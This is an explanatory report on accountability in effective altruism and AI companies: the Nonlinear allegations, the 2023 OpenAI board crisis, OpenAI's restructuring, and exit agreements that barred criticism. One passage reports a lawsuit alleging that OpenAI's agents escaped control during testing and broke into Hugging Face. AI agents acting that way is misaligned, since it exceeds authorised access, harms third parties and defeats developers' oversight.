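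In her reply, Woods also wrote that one of the complainants had accused 28 people of abuse, including most of her previous employers. If true, this is relevant to the complainant's credibility, and an organisation must be free to answer its accusers. But outsiders cannot easily check this claim, and the complainants had said they feared a public attack on their characters.

### Whether journalists would have waited

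TracingWoodgrains called Pace's post careless and destructive. The criticism rests largely on Pace having put his list of allegations to Nonlinear's three founders only after he had set a publication date, although they were among the five people present for most of the disputed events. The American Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to verify information before releasing it and says that speed does not excuse inaccuracy.

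Habryka answered that Lightcone could never have published under such a standard. To test this, he and TracingWoodgrains wrote an anonymised version of the situation, recorded their opposite predictions and asked three journalists what they would do. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed publication. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic said she would have been very wary of promising sources a date in the first place. Jesse Singal said it depended on the evidence, which the accused group should be able to produce fairly quickly. Three journalists are a small sample, and Herzog and Singal employ TracingWoodgrains, but none of the three said they would simply publish.

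Most mainstream American newspapers also forbid paying sources, because payment gives a source a reason to say what the reporter wants to hear. European papers are less strict. Pace paid only after publication and told his readers, which reduces the problem. But his messages show that he was thinking of discussing a payment with the two employees in April, months before he finished, so the prospect of money may have influenced what they told him.

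Habryka said that several of the supposed falsehoods were accurate. He also said that Pace had aimed to bring circulating complaints into the open, where Nonlinear could refute them, and not to pass judgement. That is hard to reconcile with Pace's post, which predicted that Nonlinear would probably "chew up and spit out" more young idealists if it kept hiring. Pace also recommended excluding the founders from professional communities. Within days, he had to edit a sentence that accused Drew Spartz, along with the other two, of intimidating the employees.

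TracingWoodgrains wanted Lightcone to retract the post and apologise, as a judge declares a mistrial. This goes too far, because errors about food and pay do not invalidate what other witnesses said about intimidation. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who commented on the critique, argued more convincingly that Pace should have waited even if the founders were terrible people. By mixing strong accusations with weak ones, Pace had left most readers unsure what to believe.

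Nonlinear lost a good deal of support by threatening to sue. One reader said the threat had reduced their sympathy "by about 98%". A commenter on Pace's post argued that threatening to ruin a blogger financially is wrong even in a good cause, such as countering a false claim that malaria nets are useless. Kaufman also feared that a habit of suing would keep true reports of abuse from coming out. But he could not call this threat wrong, because the founders had first asked for a week to show their evidence and threatened to sue only when Pace refused.

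### Other places to complain

In mid-2022 the two employees had already taken their complaints privately to CEA's community health team, which handles reports of bad behaviour in the movement, and asked it not to tell Nonlinear. Catherine Low, one of the team's liaisons, said in a statement collected in *All of Catherine Low's Comments + Replies* that the team had looked into the matter and had known of many of the concerns before Pace published them. The team restricted Nonlinear's talks and sessions at events, and from May 2023 it considered barring the founders from future conferences, but it issued no public warning.

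Under this arrangement, the founders lost opportunities over accusations they had not heard and could not answer, while people thinking of working for them learned nothing about those accusations. The team also knew of an application to one of the movement's funds, reportedly for salaries to set up a recruiting agency, and chose not to advise the fund to reject it. Low has explained that when the team is worried only about someone's conduct in person, it generally does not try to block funding for remote or intellectual work. This policy makes sense for a researcher who works alone, but much less sense for an employer accused of mistreating staff.

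Pace called the team an "institutionalized whisper network" and suggested disbanding it, because people wrongly expected it to protect them. Four of his interviewees had spoken only on condition that he kept their information from the team, and some of them feared for their funding. Chana, one of the team's managers, replied under *Notes on an Investigation* that the team exists to help the movement do good and does not see justice as its mission. She said it rarely publishes findings, partly because people ask for confidentiality and partly because a careful account takes a long time to write. The team was then receiving about 20 complaints a year. Its defenders pointed out that nobody hears about the ones it resolves quietly, and they are right that its usual performance can't be judged from one failure.

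The team has since considered leaving CEA or focusing more on AI safety, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects*. Low was still posting on the team's behalf in September 2025. People can still reasonably go to the team for advice or to add to a pattern of reports, but those who want a ruling or a public warning are unlikely to get one.

The other options also had drawbacks:

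- **Funders** could have demanded accounts and proper contracts before paying. They had less influence than usual over an organisation with a rich founder, and staff who hoped for grants of their own had reason not to approach them.
- **Employment law** offers the fairest procedure, since a court or labour agency can make both sides produce records. But the project manager did not claim that Nonlinear had failed to pay her, and isolation and fear are hard to turn into a legal claim, especially when the workplace keeps changing country.
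- **The press** would have supplied editors and lawyers. In return, as Lewis explained, sources give up control over the story and its timing. A newspaper might also have decided that a dispute over two jobs was too small to cover.

The employees could also have published their own account, but when they considered it in 2022 they were unwilling. Whatever its faults, Pace's work made it possible for the assistant to speak. After the post appeared, she wrote a long public comment saying that she could now talk about experiences she had previously found painful and frightening to discuss.

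### What another week would have cost

The danger that somebody else would get hurt before publication, which is the usual argument for publishing quickly, was small in this case. Nonlinear had taken on two live-in employees in about 130 weeks, so the chance that another would join in any particular week was roughly 1.5%. The founders had also told Pace that they would not repeat the experiment. Two days before publication, Pace told them that he expected them to be able to prove some of what they had said, so he had good reason to believe that he was about to publish errors about named people.

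A longer wait would have left Pace's sources dreading reprisals for another week. He owed them protection and a say in what he revealed about them, but he could have given them both without promising to publish on a fixed date regardless of new evidence. To limit the delay, Kaufman suggested that an accuser send the accused every factual claim, agree on a deadline for evidence, and ask them to start with the claims they consider most clearly wrong. If they produce nothing useful within a few days, the accuser can fairly assume that they are bluffing. New accusations would extend the deadline. Kaufman also wanted writers to tell readers which statements they have verified and which they are passing on. How much notice a critic owes also depends on who is accused, and the question has come up again in disputes over how to criticise Anthropic, which can defend itself far more easily than a group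 of three people can.

A short, hedged warning in March, like the one Pace drafted for the office chat, might have protected newcomers sooner and done the founders less harm if it was mistaken. His sources had understandable reasons for opposing it. By the end of August, though, he could have given the founders a fair hearing and still published on the date his sources expected. The two employees gave their written consent on 30 August, and he published on 7 September. If he had sent the founders his full list of claims the day he got that consent, they would have had the week they asked for.

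## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman

Unlike Nonlinear's staff, who had nobody above the founders to complain to, senior staff at OpenAI could go to a board of directors with full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed him. Within five days, the board had agreed to take him back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

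### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 its leaders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and let investors earn profits up to a cap. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation and owed its legal duty to the mission, so it could lawfully make a decision that cost investors billions. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes OpenAI's claim that its primary duty is to humanity, along with similar claims by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic relies on a separate trust to elect most of its directors.

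Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). These three held no shares in OpenAI. Two had ties to effective altruism, since Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. A majority of six is four, so Altman's opponents needed Sutskever and all three outsiders.

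### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In OpenAI's announcement (2023), they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

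Over the weekend, investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace him, moved to rehire him, according to Fortune (2023). The directors also seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge, according to TMTPost's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

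By Monday morning Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research unit to run. Staff then published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

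### What the directors had seen

Toner gave the first detailed public account of the directors' reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024, which is transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to the directors. By her account, they learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he also gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

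Sutskever's evidence came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering proof of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he wrote up the evidence at the board's request, in a document he had earlier said was 52 pages long, and that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. The document also accused Altman of setting executives against one another. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of a New Yorker investigation, describes about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, which Sutskever sent to other directors as disappearing messages.

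Toner's testimony, reported by Fortune (2026), fits this account. She said that no single event had led the board to dismiss Altman, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight.

Murati and Sutskever both worked closely with Altman, and it matters that they had reached similar conclusions about him, but they were not independent witnesses. Murati had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's document, and Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that some of it relied on second-hand knowledge. The directors therefore had several complaints about Altman but fewer separate sources than the document's length suggested.

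Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the complaints were true, because on 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. He had accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and wanted the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's later restructuring. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk promised to appeal. His company xAI has since appealed in a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

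### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman has said he significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on a model it already had, and few people there expected it to become famous, so a busy executive might honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. OpenAI has also said that Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund was temporary and that he earned nothing from it. This is a weaker defence, because directors who rely on a colleague's claim to have no financial interest need to know that he legally owns the company's investment fund, even if he makes no money from it.

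The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, with findings that support each side in part:

- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The decision came from a loss of trust, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.
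- The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to respond.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman. But the finding that his conduct did not require dismissal does not settle whether he had misled the directors, and neither does the rest of the summary. If anything, the summary supports the directors on this point, since they had publicly accused him of a lack of candour and WilmerHale found that this was their real reason for dismissing him.

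Toner says Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, and Sutskever reportedly made a similar charge in his memos. Directors can lose trust in someone over this without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The finding about safety therefore does not answer Toner's complaint, although Taylor cited it in his reply to her interview as though it did.

OpenAI (2023) named Taylor and Summers as the committee that chose the law firm and oversaw its work. They owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied to the board would have put them in a very awkward position. This was a good reason to publish the full report, though it does not show that they influenced the lawyers. The committee released only a summary, and Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that employees, the press and the public had never seen the rest.

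### Whether a director may criticise the company

A month before the dismissal, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can make believable promises about AI. The three wrote favourably about Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, and suggested that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry. Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

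Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In March 2024 Altman said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace and care, but he did not say he had lied.

If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the board would have split three to three and his opponents could not have dismissed him.

Altman had a reasonable complaint. Readers give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she has inside knowledge, and a competitor or regulator can use that criticism against the company. In an ordinary business, a director who thinks the company is behaving badly would normally raise this with the board and resign if she failed to persuade her colleagues. Toner could at least have warned the other directors before publication.

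But she was a director of a charity, and her duty was to its mission, not to OpenAI's reputation or sales. She also discussed public events and disclosed nothing the board had said in private. If directors of such a charity may only praise the company it controls, outsiders learn nothing from their support. A sensible rule would let a director publish criticism based on public information, as long as she says she is a director and gives the company a chance to correct errors. Disclosing confidential information would be a much better reason to remove a director.

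### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about the company. Most of their independent information came from two executives who worked under him and could not easily speak in public. OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what many former staff could say, probably made other witnesses harder to find.

Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She may be right, but secrecy prevented them from preparing properly. They did not hire outside lawyers to test the evidence first or tell Microsoft in good time. They also did not hear Altman's answer, whereas Ben Pace spoke to Nonlinear's founders before he accused them.

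Because the directors had planned in secret, they also had little to say once the plan was public. Employees wanted to know what Altman had done, and the board's phrase "not consistently candid" could have meant anything from a minor omission to fraud. The directors may have feared exposing their sources or inviting a lawsuit, but two or three provable examples would have given staff some reason to wait. Shear, the chief executive they had just appointed, reportedly threatened to leave unless they gave him their reasons in writing.

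Employees also held a stake in the company's profits and expected to sell some of it soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft's offer gave staff somewhere else to go, which took away most of the board's power. The nonprofit legally controlled the company, but nobody could make the researchers stay, and without them the directors would have controlled very little.

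A committed successor might have kept more people at OpenAI. Murati, the directors' first choice, had shared the concerns about Altman and given Sutskever evidence, yet within two days she was trying to rehire Altman. The directors had not made sure she would support their decision under pressure. Their next choice had never worked at OpenAI and had no time to win the staff's loyalty.

### The case for the staff and investors

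The letter can also be seen as a successful check on the board. Four people had put a large company at risk for reasons they would not explain. They had not heard Altman's side, and some of their evidence was second-hand. Staff worked with Altman and knew things about him that part-time directors did not. Just after removing him, the directors made matters worse by holding talks about giving the company to Anthropic, a competitor that one of them had praised in print. On this view, over 90% of the workforce rightly judged that the board had not justified its decision.

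This argument justifies the demand for an explanation. It is less convincing as a defence of Altman, because the signatures are weak evidence of his honesty. Staff had not seen Sutskever's document. They also had money at stake and could see their colleagues signing, so the 700 signatures represented far fewer than 700 independent judgements. Sutskever himself signed, and later said that he had been trying to save the company. Yet he testified in 2026 that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. At least one person, then, signed only because he preferred Altman's return to OpenAI's collapse, and others may have done the same.

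A better settlement would have brought Altman back temporarily, kept at least one of his accusers on the board alongside D'Angelo, and included a promise to publish the investigation. The staff's demand that the whole board resign made this less likely. The staff had asked why Altman was dismissed, but once he returned they had little power or incentive to keep asking.

### What the foundation kept in 2025

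Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to the dismissal. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health and education, and the business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

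The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to object. After a review that lasted more than a year, they let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the three arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
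|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

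The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. It would also keep that control if the company issued more shares. The foundation's directors could give up the Class N shares, but under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) they must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken those rights.

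Shareholders can now remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, a power that investors lacked in 2023, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and the foundation held 26%. If votes follow those stakes, removing a director whom the foundation supported would take about 90% of the shares that the foundation does not own, which would be impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would then appoint the replacement.

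The foundation's safety and security committee can block a model's release even when the company's risk rules would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This access partly addresses the old board's lack of information. However, he sees mostly what management chooses to send the directors, and the committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

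Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group also worried that the right to extra shares would give the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but it offers little reassurance because it lasted only five days.

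### The first year of the new structure

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, found that by October 2026 nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The overlap matters because, if the company's board failed in its duty, nine of the foundation's directors would have to vote on whether to remove themselves.

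Some directors also have their own business interests. The reviewers report that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. D'Angelo was one of the directors without OpenAI equity in 2023. The reviewers also write that the agreement with California requires the foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but the agreement contains no such term. It only entitles the foundation to reasonable help from the company's staff.

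In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the foundation and the company over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

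The attack happened during testing, so the committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented it. Its broader authority to review how OpenAI develops models might have prevented it, if its members had known what was happening. Bonta, the California Attorney General, brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He can use subpoenas, which the directors in 2023 could not, but his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI has answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

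## Exit agreements that barred criticism, and protection for staff who speak

A regulator who learns little from a company's own answers can question its former employees. Until May 2024 OpenAI made this harder by asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and telling them they could lose their shares if they refused. Anthropic had a milder version of this practice and ended it that summer.

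### What departing OpenAI staff signed

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which vests in stages as they work long enough to earn it. Its contracts allowed the company to take back vested equity, which people in the technology industry assume a company cannot do. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested equity.

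The release limited what people could say as well as stopping them from suing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the following weeks, quotes its main clauses. Employees agreed never to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and to accept liability for all the damage that a breach might cause OpenAI. A passage from Vox's first report, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, adds that even admitting the agreement existed would break it, and that people who signed and later broke it could also lose their equity. Former employees therefore couldn't safely warn friends still at OpenAI about what they would have to sign.

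Employers who want a departing employee's silence usually pay for it with severance money the employee has not yet earned, but OpenAI offered people only what they already owned. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers also expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that OpenAI always gave people more time when they held out for it, but they could not have known this in advance.

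One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events where shareholders in a private company can sell their shares for cash. He would have kept his equity but might have had no way to sell it.

This pressure could affect only people who had equity to lose, had read the papers closely and believed OpenAI would act on them. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 had no equity, because the company was then only a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, signed the release when she left. She assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. Lawyers have since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable.

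### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in 2024 because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", he said in an interview quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. He did not sign the exit agreement, so he had made no promise to keep it secret. Kelsey Piper of Vox began reporting on the agreements, and other former employees gave her documents. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, but this may be an exaggeration. At least three other former employees have said the agreement did not bind them, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI never offered it.

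Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then found Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Kwon's on a separation letter that plainly stated the equity condition. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. Kwon's account is harder to accept, because the letter was short and the condition was its main point. Mowshowitz also reports that papers signed by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, still contained such language on 29 April 2024, after the company, by its own account, had discovered the problem.

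On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from the old one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

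The retreat left several loose ends:

- Some letters told former staff only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Mowshowitz doubted that such a letter was legally binding, and companies can change their intentions.
- Other letters lifted the ban on criticism but did not mention the secrecy clause. One former employee had to ask for permission before telling anyone about the release.
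- OpenAI said it expected former employees to go on selling shares at the same price "regardless of where they work". It did not promise this regardless of what they said about the company.
- The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mowshowitz guessed that these covered people such as Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. If so, Amodei and OpenAI may have had to go on being polite about each other.

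### Anthropic's secret agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also paid at least one employee to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He had this from private sources. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed much of this. He said that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. It had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

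Habryka called that last statement a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, a former employee, published the wording of his own agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, and it clearly covers the "terms and existence" of the deal. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about it, and the company later said it had not meant to deny that secret agreements existed. So McCandlish's description was wrong about at least one agreement, but there is no good evidence that he meant to deceive anyone.

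Nanda's agreement allows a comparison with OpenAI's papers:

| Term | OpenAI's standard papers | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The employee may not disparage OpenAI | Neither side may make "disparaging or untrue" remarks about the other |
| Secrecy | The employee must keep the terms secret forever | Both sides must keep the agreement's terms and existence secret |
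| Exceptions | None in the clauses quoted on LessWrong | Protected whistleblowing under British law, and reports to police or regulators |
| What the employee received | Equity already earned | A cash payment |
| Cost of refusing | Loss of vested equity, or of the chance to sell it | Loss of the payment; he had no equity |
| Legal advice | Seven days to sign in some cases | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer |
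| Later release | Most former staff in May 2024, with exceptions | A full release when he asked in July 2024 |

This comparison is between OpenAI's standard form and a single contract, Nanda's, which followed British law, so Anthropic's American agreements may have differed. OpenAI's terms were still clearly worse for the employee, because Nanda could have turned down the money and left with everything he had earned. He wrote, though, that he hadn't seriously considered refusing and had undervalued his freedom to speak.

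A commenter with startup experience defended Anthropic by pointing out that ordinary severance templates contain both clauses. Employers want to limit lawsuits and stop staff from comparing payments, so Anthropic's lawyers probably added the terms out of habit. But the problem with such clauses was widely known in the field by late May 2024. Anthropic corrected its own but didn't tell the public until Habryka pressed it, when it could have announced the change on 1 June.

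### What silence tells outsiders

Habryka's claim that the two practices did similar damage is right about one group, people trying to judge the companies from outside. If hundreds of people have left a company and hardly any complain, outsiders will reasonably think better of it. A secret agreement makes this inference unreliable, and outsiders see no sign of the problem.

Former employees' silence can badly mislead outsiders who don't know about the agreements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. If it is, each of 20 former employees has a 10% chance of saying so publicly, and they decide independently. The probability that all 20 keep quiet is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so their silence should lower the outsider's estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 1), or about 11%. But if all 20 have signed agreements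 and will keep quiet whatever they know, the estimate should stay at 50%. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will still lower it to 11%.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy modelled on the "warrant canaries" of internet companies. A company that has never received a secret government order posts a notice saying so, and takes it down if an order arrives. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company could say that they were, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. In the example, if ten of the 20 confirm that they are free and still have no complaint, the estimate falls to about 26%.

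The post listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported being released from their agreements. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Some of those listed held jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI, such as Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI safety institute. One commenter doubted that the agreements mattered much for officials and evaluators, because to look impartial they already avoid criticising particular companies. Another replied that a hidden financial reason to stay silent is a serious matter when such a person does feel compelled to speak.

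Barnes thought other pressures did more than the exit agreements to keep researchers quiet. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already forbid employees to reveal what they saw at work, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information. Companies can also punish critics informally, by collaborating with them less or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. If she is right, abolishing the exit agreements freed former employees to give their opinions but did much less to help them reveal evidence.

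### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies addressed these other pressures on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Nanda signed too. He was still under his secret agreement with Anthropic, which he could not mention. The signers argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments don't, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, when many of the risks from AI break no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

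1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will allow staff to raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets are protected.
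4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle was the easiest to accept, since OpenAI had promised much of it two weeks earlier. The fourth is the hardest, because an AI company holds information that could do real harm if it became public, including details of its security and its models' dangerous abilities. A company with thousands of employees could expect some of them to misjudge what is safe to release, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Managers who expected leaks would probably tell their staff less, so fewer people inside the company could notice a problem.

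The signers partly anticipated this. They accepted that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel, where one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, and a company will judge its own hotline more favourably than a frustrated employee will. The sensible solution is to let staff take confidential information to a public official who can keep it secret and has the power to investigate. Staff would then publish only if the official did nothing.

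The letter also describes no particular incident, an omission Platformer questioned in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing", but readers had to take his word for it. The lack of specifics weakened the letter as an accusation but supported its complaint, because the signers could hardly publish internal evidence under the rules they were objecting to.

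Barnes favoured another idea, which she credited to Christiano. Companies would mark some of their public promises as "underlined", such as a promise to pause development at a certain level of danger, and employees could anonymously attach corrections that appeared next to them. Employees could tell readers that a promise was misleading without revealing any secrets. A company would need courage to try this, and someone independent would have to run it.

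### What the law protects

California has gone furthest towards letting staff report to officials. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers may not prevent covered employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can report such a danger even if nobody has broken a law, which partly answers the letter's complaint.

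The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's older laws, which focus on illegal conduct. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to disclosures to journalists or posts on a forum.

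SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors of reports at least quarterly. Such reports could have given OpenAI's directors more evidence in 2023.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including contractors, former staff and current employees, whatever their role. It would protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators, and would prevent companies from making people sign these rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

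Until such a law passes, many staff depend on their employer's own rules, which they can rarely compare before taking a job. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserves credit for that, even though it did so after the scandal over its exit agreements.

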